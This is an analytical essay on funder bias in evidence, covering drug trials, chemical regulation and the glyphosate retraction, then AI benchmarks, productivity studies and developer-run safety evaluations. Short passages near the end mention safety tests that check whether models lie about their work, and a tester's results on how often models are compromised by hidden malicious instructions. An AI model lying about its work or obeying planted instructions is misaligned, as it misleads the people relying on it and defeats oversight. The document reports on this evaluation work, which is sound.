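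A funder-based discount would therefore mark down most of the evidence in every file. In effect, it would raise the standard of proof for everybody without helping a regulator tell a good application from a bad one. Suppose a regulator wants evidence as strong as two significant trials with likelihood ratios of 16 each, or 256 combined. If it discounts each company trial to a ratio of 4, it needs four trials (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256). The company would also pay for the two extra trials, and if it biased all four in the same way, they would not be independent and their combined ratio would be well below 256.

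Regulators have mostly taken a different approach. They restrict what a sponsor can do to a study, and then they check what it did.

### What drug regulators check

In the United States, a company must send the FDA its protocol before it gives an unapproved drug to patients. It usually meets FDA staff before the large late-stage trials. It can also ask the agency to review a trial's design and planned analysis and to put any agreement in writing. Because reviewers have the original plan, they can tell if the company later swaps the main outcome for a better-looking one. They can also object to an unfair dose before the trial starts. They have less power over weak comparators, because American law requires a company to show that its drug works, not that it beats the best existing treatment.

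The application has to cover failed trials too, as the FDA's antidepressant files showed. The agency also gets each patient's data, so its statisticians can put excluded patients back into the analysis or try another way of handling dropouts. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied on companies' analyses and study reports, and did not begin a pilot on analysing patient-level data until 2022. Inspectors also visit some clinics and compare patients' records with the data the company submitted.

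Since 1999, the FDA has required companies to disclose certain financial interests of the researchers who run their trials, such as pay that depends on the result, a patent on the product or a large shareholding. If an interest raises a serious question about the data, the FDA can audit the data, ask for another study or refuse to rely on the trial. It considers whether blinding, objective outcomes or a large number of investigators would have limited the bias. The company's payment for the trial itself doesn't count as an interest, so the rule covers only the incentives that differ from one company trial to another.

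### Test guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice

Pesticide and chemical regulators rely heavily on animal tests. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes test guidelines that specify details such as the number of animals, the length of the study and the organs to examine. Separate rules, called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), govern how laboratories run and record their work. The National Research Council's *Review of EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) Process* (2014) explains that GLP covers the animals' health and identification, contaminants in their feed, and the purity of the test substance, among other things. Laboratories must also keep their raw data for inspectors. Under a 1981 OECD decision, member countries accept one another's safety data if the study followed both the guidelines and GLP. Discounting studies because the applicant paid for them would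 be hard to reconcile with that agreement.

Industry representatives have argued that good laboratory practice (GLP) rules already deal with funder bias. Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, replied in 2013 that GLP exists because of misconduct. In the 1970s, American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested products for many companies, had falsified results, and the GLP rules followed. The rules make fabrication much harder to hide. But a laboratory can keep perfect records of a study that had little chance of finding harm, for instance because it used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen.

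The choice of dose can matter just as much. The OECD guideline for cancer tests calls for at least 50 animals of each sex in each group. Suppose a tumour never occurs in untreated male rats, and a chemical causes it in 5% of treated ones. With a statistical test that looks only for an increase, the result is significant if at least 5 of the 50 treated males develop the tumour, which will happen in about 10% of such studies. Even a faultless study would usually miss the effect, so a null result would be only about 1.1 times as likely if the chemical were safe as if it caused the tumour at this rate. At a dose high enough to cause the tumour in 20% of the animals, a study of the same size would detect the effect 98% of the time. A reader could not tell from GLP compliance or the funder's name which dose the laboratory had used.

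Regulators have often graded studies with a scheme that Klimisch and two colleagues at the chemical company BASF published in 1997. Its four categories are reliable without restriction, reliable with restrictions, not reliable, and not assignable. According to the National Research Council, the top grade goes to tests that follow accepted guidelines and comply with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). University laboratories seldom do both, because GLP is expensive and their research often concerns effects that no guideline covers. The scheme therefore tends to favour industry studies, even though funding is not one of its criteria. The council noted that many high-quality studies don't comply with GLP.

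Researchers who study harm to wildlife have developed an alternative called CRED. It keeps four similar categories but applies 20 detailed criteria, partly so that regulators don't exclude a good study just because it didn't follow a standard protocol. In a trial of both methods, assessors found CRED more accurate, more consistent and less dependent on expert judgement, according to the National Academies' *The Use of Systematic Review in EPA's Toxic Substances Control Act Risk* (2021).

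That review also criticised a scoring system the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had devised for industrial chemicals. The system rated studies of human populations on 22 measures, and a single "unacceptable" rating removed a study from the analysis. If reviewers wrongly gave that rating on 2% of measures, they would throw out 36% of sound studies (1 − 0.98²²). EDF (2018) had warned that the system risked discounting studies that didn't follow official guidelines, and had asked the EPA to consider financial conflicts of interest. The National Academies advised the EPA to drop the numerical scores and to stop excluding studies for poor quality.

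### The dispute over the EPA's chemical reviews

The EPA also runs the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which assesses the health hazards of chemicals but doesn't license products. The usual argument against discounting studies by funder is much weaker for IRIS. Its reviews rely on publicly available, peer-reviewed research, some from industry and some from universities and public agencies, so funding could help reviewers distinguish between studies.

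In 2014, the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, recommended that IRIS reviewers consider funding sources when judging risk of bias. Its evidence came mainly from drug trials in people, including an earlier version of Lundh's Cochrane review, and it acknowledged that much less was known about animal research. The one animal example it cited, a 2014 study of statins by Krauth and colleagues, counts against a simple discount for industry funding, because the studies without industry funding reported larger benefits than the industry-funded ones. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to avoid overestimating its drug.

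Four years later, a National Academies progress review found that the EPA recorded who funded each study, but that it was unclear how the agency used the information. The Academies then reviewed a 2020 draft of the IRIS staff handbook. Their announcement of the results, *New Report Recommends Changes to Handbook for EPA's Integrated Risk Information System* (2021), again asked for guidance on detecting and assessing funding bias. The full report, *Review of U.S. EPA's ORD Staff Handbook for Developing IRIS Assessments* (2022), stated that the EPA had not addressed the 2014 recommendation and that evidence of funding bias had grown since then, including in animal research. It noted that the draft didn't mention funding bias, although the EPA's software had an apparently optional field for funders and authors' conflicts of interest.

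The EPA released the final *ORD Staff Handbook for Developing IRIS Assessments* in December 2022. According to the agency's summary, the handbook implements the Academies' recommendations. Critics at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) write in UCSF PRHE's *Systematic Review* (2025) that the EPA "has not yet acted" on the advice about funding. They want reviewers to flag industry sponsorship as a risk of bias, but stress that this wouldn't mean excluding industry studies. IRIS does ask people who submit studies to disclose who paid for them, as Denison and McCormick describe, but reviewers can't tell from disclosure alone how to use that information.

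The UCSF programme helped to develop the Navigation Guide, a method that does count funding. Its reviewers rate each study from low to high risk of bias on several separate items, including poor measurement of exposure, selective reporting, and support from anyone with a financial interest in the chemical. They don't combine the ratings into a total score, so an industry study with good methods is marked down only for its funding and stays in the review.

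Reviewers can still count one fault twice, for instance by marking a study down for an omitted outcome under both selective reporting and funding. The National Academies raised a similar worry about other overlapping items in the EPA's handbook. Their 2021 panel had recommended either the Navigation Guide or a tool from the government's Office of Health Assessment and Translation. The Office's tool has five categories of bias, and funding isn't one of them. The Academies have therefore supported considering the funder but haven't consistently insisted on rating it separately.

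Political changes have since superseded the argument. In May 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to follow "gold standard science", defined in part as science "without conflicts of interest". Taken literally, that would rule out every company's study of its own product, but pesticide law still requires companies to submit such studies. In July 2025, the EPA announced it would close its Office of Research and Development, which ran IRIS.

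### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller that Monsanto developed and Bayer now owns. In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard.

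IARC considers only publicly available studies and data, while EFSA also had the unpublished reports that manufacturers must submit. IARC had no rule against industry studies, but its requirement excluded many of them. For example, a 2015 review by Helmut Greim and colleagues, one of whom worked for Monsanto, summarised 14 long-term rodent studies and found no evidence that glyphosate caused cancer. IARC's experts said the article and its supplement didn't give enough data to evaluate those studies.

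In 2019 Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, compared the tests for genetic damage used by IARC and the EPA, which also judged glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. He found a similar split. The EPA had used mostly unpublished studies commissioned by manufacturers, 99% of which were negative, while IARC had used mostly published studies, 70% of which were positive. Funding can't explain the whole gap, because IARC gave more weight to tests of complete weedkillers, which contain other chemicals, while the EPA concentrated on glyphosate alone. Journals may also be less likely to publish negative results.

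The agencies disagreed even about some of the same industry data. IARC based part of its case on tumours in mice from manufacturers' studies whose results were in public documents. It looked for a trend across doses and found one. European reviewers gave more weight to comparisons of each treated group with the untreated mice, and to how often untreated mice in other studies developed such tumours. Discounting industry-funded studies couldn't have settled which analysis was right.

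In 2017, an American court case revealed internal Monsanto emails about a review of glyphosate's safety that Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro had published in 2000. The emails suggested that Monsanto employees had written parts of the review without being named as authors. EFSA responded that year that the allegations, even if true, would not change its assessment, because its experts had relied on the original studies and not on other people's summaries of them. The Williams review and another disputed article were two of about 700 references in EFSA's toxicology assessment, and both had disclosed Monsanto's support.

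EFSA's first argument is good, because a review article contains no new data and a regulator that has the underlying reports loses little by ignoring it. EFSA's point about disclosure is weaker, because telling readers that a company supported an article is very different from telling them that the company's employees helped write it.

The journal, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, retracted the review at the end of November 2025, though the notice is dated 4 December. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) notes that the emails had become public eight years earlier. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's two editors-in-chief, objected to the hidden role of Monsanto's employees. He also wrote that the review had relied "solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto" and ignored other long-term studies,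 according to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. The notice, quoted in Nestle (2026), added that the authors may have received undisclosed payments from the company. It took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

Sixty-six scientists have asked the journal to reverse the decision. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that the retraction notice identified no scientific error. They say the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, that Monsanto had no right to share them, and that the review disclosed the omission. If so, the studies' results weren't the reason for leaving them out, which makes the omission much less serious than publication bias. This doesn't address the objection to hidden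 authorship, but the editorial also cites a 2017 inquiry by Williams's medical college that found no evidence of ghostwriting.

The editorial also cites later reviews as independent support, but some are less independent than that suggests. Williams was the lead author of a 2016 paper by four expert panels, and Greim, whose 2015 review it cites, signed the editorial. The assessments by regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States are stronger support, because their staff could examine the full study reports. Borgert and colleagues themselves apply a funder-based discount when they object that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to campaigns of litigation against industry, paid for a 2025 paper criticising the Williams review.

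The EPA has said that it considered more than 6,000 studies of glyphosate and that its updated assessment, due for public comment in 2026, will not rely on the retracted article (The New Lede, *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). The retraction matters more to people without access to the manufacturers' reports, who had to rely mostly on published reviews like this one, which other papers had cited more than 1,200 times.

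### Testing the regulators' reasons

One reason for regulators to ignore funding is that they could otherwise lose in court. American judges can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks support in the record. If the law made a company pay for a study, the company could fairly complain if the agency then gave the study less weight for being company-funded. But the legal risk only rules out a discount that the agency can't justify with evidence. The FDA's rule on researchers' finances shows that an agency can take money into account if it says in advance which financial interests matter and what it will do about them. The legal risk is also unrelated to how reliable company studies are.

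Regulators also judge studies by method in order to treat applicants equally. However, applicants all pay for their own studies, so a uniform discount would also treat them alike, though it would be unfair to careful companies. Nor are the existing rules neutral, since a university laboratory's well-designed study that finds harm may be rated less reliable on the Klimisch scale than a company's study that was too insensitive to find any. Regulators who want equal treatment should ask the same questions about blinding, dose and statistical power of both studies.

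The best reason for regulators to judge studies by method is that they have access to the raw data. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 company trials had a hidden fault that guaranteed a positive result, which cut the likelihood ratio from 7 to 2.7. If a regulator's checks exposed 15 of those 20, the ratio for the remaining 85 trials would be 4.7. If they exposed 19, it would be 6.3, and hardly any discount would remain. For a doctor who has only the published paper, the ratio is still 2.7.

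Judging studies by method works only if the regulator checks them and acts on what it finds. The FDA had the heart-attack results for Vioxx almost two years before the drug's label changed. Outsiders also have to trust checks they can't repeat. EFSA refused to release parts of the glyphosate cancer studies until the EU's General Court ruled against it in 2019.

IARC applies its conflict-of-interest rules to people. According to UCSF PRHE's *Scientific Integrity* (2025), scientists with a relevant financial conflict may attend IARC meetings as invited specialists if they have essential knowledge, but they can't draft the sections on cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. IARC can therefore draw on their expertise without giving them a vote, though the experts who do vote still have to decide how far to trust the industry studies.

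### Alternatives to a discount

In 2017, more than a million Europeans signed a petition calling on the EU to ban glyphosate and to base pesticide approvals only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The EU kept the system in which companies pay for the studies, but since March 2021 both companies and laboratories have had to notify EFSA of studies commissioned to support an application. If a company, without good reason, leaves out a notified study or submits one it never notified, EFSA can refuse to process the application until the company corrects this. EFSA also publishes most of the supporting studies.

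Notification makes it harder for a company to commission three studies and submit the best one. It is less useful against exploratory work a company does before commissioning the official study, and it doesn't affect the choice of dose or species. In 2014, the National Research Council suggested that the EPA consider a similar registry for toxicology studies. In 2018, the National Academies didn't assess progress on that suggestion because it went beyond the scope of IRIS.

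Companies can also pay into a common fund that somebody else controls. Since 2005, Italy has charged drug companies 5% of what they spend on promotion, and its medicines agency has used the money for independent research. Such a fund can pay for trials that no company wants to run, such as a comparison with an old generic drug. In the United States, the EPA and the motor industry set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 and shared its core costs. When industry groups disputed a Harvard study linking fine-particle pollution to earlier deaths, the institute had an independent team reanalyse the original data. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the result, which was unwelcome to the motor industry. Pooling doesn't help if the companies keep control. For example, glyphosate manufacturers submitted their European application as a consortium, and all of them wanted approval.

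A more thorough reform would have the regulator choose the laboratory and the design and charge the company, so that the laboratory no longer depended on the company for its next contract. EU law already allows EFSA to commission studies at public expense to verify disputed evidence in exceptional cases. Commissioning studies routinely for drugs would be expensive but conceivable. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024. The median phase 3 trial costs $21.4 million, so one extra trial of each drug would cost about $1.1 billion a year, or a little over 2% of the budget of the National Institutes of Health. The real cost would probably be higher, because a few very large trials raise the average well above the median.

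Publicly funded testing doesn't always settle disputes about a chemical's safety. American government agencies paid for CLARITY-BPA, a large study of bisphenol A. An FDA laboratory ran a GLP study in rats and supplied animals and tissue to more than a dozen university teams. In 2018, the FDA interpreted the GLP study as supporting the safety of current uses. Several of the university scientists said that the results, including their own, showed harm at low doses. There was no industry sponsor, but the two sides still disagreed about which effects a safety test should measure.

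## Company evidence on how well AI products perform

An AI company can usually release a model without showing any outsider how well it works, whereas a drug company must give a regulator its trial results, including the bad ones, before it can sell a drug. The first performance figures that customers see for an AI model often come from the company that built it. A company's test of its own system is called a developer-run evaluation. Most of these evaluations use a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers.

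### How a company can raise its own score

An AI company chooses which benchmarks to report. Suppose its new model and a rival's are equally good on ten benchmarks, and the measured gap on each has a standard error of 3 points. If the company reports only its three best results, its model will seem to lead by about 3 points on average, even though every number is correct.

The company also chooses the instructions, the tools and the amount of computing power the model may use on each question. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems each time, but not the same six, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. It scored 13% on each run, or 17% if solving a problem in either run counts. A company that compared its own 17% with a rival's single-run 13% would be acting much like a drug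 company that tests its pill against too low a dose of an older one.

Customers can't see test runs that a company never reported, and AI has no general registry that would list them. Customers may also be unable to check the grading. A program can check a numerical answer, but developers often use a second AI model to grade essays or conversations. If the same company built both models, the grader may share the tested model's flaws and score its mistakes as correct. Outsiders could regrade the answers if the company published them along with the grades.

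### The best of 27 private versions

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model and publishes a ranking. A model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model at once, and that only the released version's score became public. This is the closest parallel in AI to the withheld drug trials. The team collected contests from the leaderboard site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4, compared with 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

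In the team's simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above the average version, although the paper's summary box gives about 100 points for the best of only 10. Arena replied that the advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it falls to zero as new votes come in. Arena also objected that the team chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily.

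Arena estimated only the effect of luck, while Singh and colleagues also let the versions differ in quality. If 50 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 11 points too high on average, which is Arena's figure. For the best of 20 versions to beat the average by 50 points, the scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. New votes remove the effect of luck but not the differences in quality, and Arena thinks it is good if companies can find their best model this way.

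The comparison with drug trials is therefore imperfect, because several trials of one drug all measure the same drug, so the best result is partly due to luck. A company that tests 27 versions of a model and releases the best may have a better product. But "better" here means more popular with the people who vote on the site, and a company with many private tests can tune its model to their tastes.

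Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four, so Arena was right to call it ordinary noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is harder to attribute to chance.

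Another problem with the Llama 4 score was that Meta entered a version it had customised to please human voters, which differed from the version the public could download. Arena said in a statement, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer. More votes couldn't have corrected the score, because voters were rating a different product.

Both sides had an interest in the dispute. The paper's lead authors worked for Cohere, which sells models that compete with Meta's and Google's, and they disclosed that Cohere had entered several of its own models in the ranking. Arena had its reputation to protect. In its reply, Arena disputed many of the paper's claims and pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, but it didn't dispute the count of 27. Because both sides accept that count, it needs little discounting. The 50-point estimate needs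 more because it depends on a choice that one side made.

The team wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company could test at once. Arena instead promised to mark some scores as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. Willison objected that Arena's response didn't address cherry-picking, since companies could still hide the scores of versions they dropped.

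The rules have since become stricter in some ways. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps the score of any model tested before release preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also requires a company that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions of a model and see the results privately. These rules remove most of the effect of luck on scores, but readers still can't see how the rejected versions scored.

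### Who could see the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without naming its main funder. In December, OpenAI announced o3, a model it said could solve 25% of the problems, far more than any earlier model. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

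According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch didn't mention who owned the problems or could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying.

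Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI hadn't seen (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

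Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the gap may have arisen because OpenAI gave the model better supporting software or more computing power, or tested it on a different selection of problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290. The released model may also have differed from the one announced in December. Both scores could be accurate for any of these reasons, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions. But a customer deciding whether to pay for o3 would probably have learned more from the 10% score.

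Epoch can now check whether access to the solutions helps, because it withholds some of them from OpenAI. On the main set, a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 whose solutions it didn't have. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it couldn't, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. But the 10-point difference on the main set has a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 25 points, so the test can't rule out a moderate advantage for OpenAI.

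xAI also paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model, which solved only 2% of the hardest problems, although connection errors caused some of the failures. Epoch had kept the right to publish whatever it found. This fits the evidence from medicine that a funder's control over a study matters more than the funding itself.

The benchmark also had errors unrelated to its funder. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems and corrected or removed those problems in a new version released in June 2026. A reader who had only taken a few points off OpenAI's scores would have missed these errors, which also affected other companies' scores.

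### How much faster programmers work with AI

Studies of programmers seem at first to show a large sponsorship effect. GitHub, owned by Microsoft, sells Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as people type. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked recruited programmers to write a small web server as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub.

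In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a randomised trial with the opposite result. Sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reports that they took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to make them 24% faster.

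Google's trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, and METR's later work help to separate funding from other explanations.

| Study | Programmers and tasks | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Recruits writing one small program from scratch | −56% |
| *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) | Programmers at a large company | −21% |
| METR's 2025 trial | Experienced programmers on their own projects | +19% |
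| METR (2026), returning programmers | Some of the same people, with late-2025 tools | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| METR, new recruits | Other open-source programmers, with late-2025 tools | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

GitHub and Google both had a stake in AI tools, yet their results differ by 35 percentage points. METR had no AI tool to sell, and its estimate for returning programmers changed by 37 points between the two rounds. Results can evidently differ that much between organizations with similar interests when the tasks, tools or people change, so there is no need to assume that GitHub distorted its data.

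The task probably explains much of the difference. AI models' training data includes many small web servers, but an old project has its own conventions, which its regular programmers know and the model has to infer. Experience also matters. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a large field experiment at three organisations that found about half of GitHub's gain, with less experienced programmers improving most. Every later study of a broader group also produced a figure below GitHub's.

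GitHub's interest could still have influenced its choice of task. The result could then be accurate for small new programs but misleading for a company that mostly maintains old ones. A customer can spot this by reading what the participants did, much as a doctor can spot a weak comparator.

The 2025 slowdown shouldn't be taken to describe current AI tools. METR's follow-up suggests that the late-2025 tools were probably saving time, although both confidence intervals include no change. Its estimates may also understate the time saved, because programmers who gain most from AI have the most reason to avoid an experiment that might forbid them to use it. METR warns that the speedup could be much higher among the people and tasks that dropped out. By early 2026, METR thought programmers were likely gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for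 the size of the increase, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. Many programmers have since moved from tools that suggest code to agents that write, run and correct it over many steps.

In a review, Farrag sorted 67 sources into four tiers. The top tier holds 29 peer-reviewed publications, and the second holds 18 preprints. The third holds 12 industry reports, including GitHub's research. Farrag treats these reports as supplementary evidence and warns of conflicts of interest where they apply. Companies' blog posts are in the fourth tier.

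This ranking partly discounts studies by funder, but it also depends on where they appeared. A company's study would move to the top tier if a journal accepted it, while a rigorous independent trial would stay in the second tier until a journal accepted it. *Vibe Coding* reports that the largest effects in AI's favour cluster in the lower tiers of its own quality audit. Sponsorship could explain this pattern, but so could the short, simple tasks that the early studies in those tiers tended to use.

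### A company that ranks its competitors

Iterate.ai sells AI systems to businesses. In September 2026, three of its employees published *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a benchmark that ranks eleven systems from other companies on office work such as reading spreadsheets and querying databases. *IB²* discloses that Iterate.ai's competitors sell several of these systems. The ranked companies had no chance to respond before publication, and they can't check the marking because the 128 tasks are secret.

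Iterate left its own products out of the ranking, so it couldn't rank itself first. But it had built the tasks around its own systems, and Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may suit those systems better than others. They write that this conflict "cannot be mitigated by design".

The way a company sets up a test of a rival's model can matter as much as the dose in a drug trial. Stenstrom and colleagues ran one model through three hosting companies, and it scored 26, 62 and 68 out of 100. The first host accepted only four images per request, although some tasks needed thirteen. An evaluator who wanted a competitor's model to look bad could choose that host. Much of the paper is about preventing this kind of setup mistake by checking what a host can do before testing a model on it.

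Marking rules also affect scores. The lowest-ranked system scored 41, partly because the benchmark rejected 24 of its answers for their format, although 23 of these contained a correctly formatted answer surrounded by prose. A customer whose software can ignore the extra text might have accepted them. The team set the rule before the tests and refused to rescore afterwards. This guards against tampering, but it leaves that customer without the more useful number, a score that ignores the surrounding prose.

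A reader can adopt the paper's method without trusting its ranking. The top two systems are less than 1 point apart, with an interval 6.4 points wide, so even an unbiased reader couldn't tell which was better. Running all eleven systems cost only $246 in usage fees, so an independent team could afford to repeat the exercise with its own tasks, though writing good tasks would cost far more than running them.

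### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes comparisons of their crashes with those of human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's latest analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

Waymo did the analysis and chose the comparison, but it can't leave out bad results as easily as a company can leave out a benchmark run. Companies must report crashes involving driverless cars to American regulators, who publish much of the information, so outsiders can check many of the crashes that Waymo counts. The estimate for human drivers is harder to check because it depends on which roads and times of day count as comparable, and on how many minor injury crashes people never report to the police.

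An error in that estimate would have to be very large to reverse the result. If Waymo had estimated human drivers' injury crash rate at twice its true value, its cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes. The advantage would disappear only if the estimate were more than five times too high. A sceptical reader can doubt the 82% figure and still accept that the cars had fewer injury crashes on the roads where they drove.

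### Industry money in AI research as a whole

AI research may have no equivalent of Lundh's Cochrane review of drug studies. To produce one, researchers would need to collect many pairs of scores for the same model on the same benchmark with the same settings, with one score from the developer and one from an outsider. The two scores for o3 are such a pair, but the settings probably differed. Research on social media has shown how common industry ties are and how often authors fail to declare them, but counting ties doesn't show whether they change the results.

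Without that measurement, applying medicine's figure to AI would be a mistake. AI companies face fewer rules than drug companies about registering and reporting tests, which could make their bias larger. But outsiders can repeat many AI tests within days of a model's release, and a company that expects this has less to gain from exaggerating.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend paying for continuous testing outside the leading AI companies, with some questions kept secret and others replaced regularly. This would help with several of the problems above. However, the report comes from RAND, a research organisation that it lists among those already doing such work, so RAND too has an interest in the funding.

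AI companies also give grants to outside researchers who study the harms of AI. One criticism of small grants is that a company gets credit for supporting independent research while withholding the usage records a good study would need. Small grants also tend to pay for small studies, which often miss real harms.

Suppose a chatbot doubles the share of users who develop a serious problem, from 2% to 4%. A study would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With 200 in each group, the chance is about one in five. If a company funded ten studies of that size, about eight would probably find no significant harm, and the company could quote all eight without misreporting any.

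## AI safety evaluations run or hosted by developers

Safety evaluations are harder to check than benchmark tests, which customers can often rerun themselves. They test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks, or tends to misbehave, such as by lying about its work. Companies run many of these tests before release, when nobody outside has the model. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. Outsiders do some of it, but usually on terms they must agree with the company.

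### Four arrangements

People use the word "independent" for arrangements that give an outside tester very different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | Who sees the data | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run: the company tests its own model | The company | The company | The company |
| Developer-paid: the company hires an outside firm | Both, by contract | The firm, as far as the contract allows | The firm, sometimes only with the company's approval |
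| Access-dependent: the tester takes no fee but needs permission | Both, by negotiation | The tester, as far as the company allows | The tester, after the company removes confidential material |
| Competitor-run: a rival company tests the model | The rival | The rival sees the model's answers but few internal records | The rival |

Anthropic directly funds the work under its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials of programmers, takes no fee for its assessments but can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

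*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter test of independence: whether evaluators can choose what to test, run the test, publish the result and continue their work without anyone else's approval. In the twelve African evaluation projects it studied, groups that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, money or model access had at most partial independence. This partly follows from the definition, but it's a useful reminder that testers who write every question can still depend on the company.

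A tester has more freedom with models that are already on the market. The startup Gray Swan pays for its own public tests of many companies' models and keeps control of its conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. It has also developed twelve safety tests with Nvidia. One of Nvidia's models still did worst against hidden malicious instructions, with a 94.3% chance of being compromised, so the partnership evidently didn't get Nvidia a good score.

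### Which way the developer's interest points

A drug company wants its drug to look effective and harmless. An AI company's interest in a safety result can be harder to identify. The company can release a model more easily if tests show that it behaves well, and may have to delay the release or pay for extra safeguards if they show that it is dangerously capable. But evidence of dangerous capabilities may also support what the company has told customers and investors about how powerful its model is.

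In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their systems. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't test the model.

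Anthropic's claim could be read as a finding against interest, since the company was calling its own product dangerous and giving up sales, or as advertising. In the earlier example, a maker and a rival tilt their results by equal amounts. A reader who thought either tilt equally likely would give a negative result a ratio of (70 + 98) ÷ (10 + 59), or about 2.4 to 1, slightly weaker than the 3 to 1 from a source with no stake. So if readers can't tell which way a company leans, they shouldn't give its claim extra weight for candour or discount it heavily for hype.

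Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the claim against the public evidence that June and assessed the two abilities separately. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks for exploiting known weaknesses and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models because they looked at scores from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

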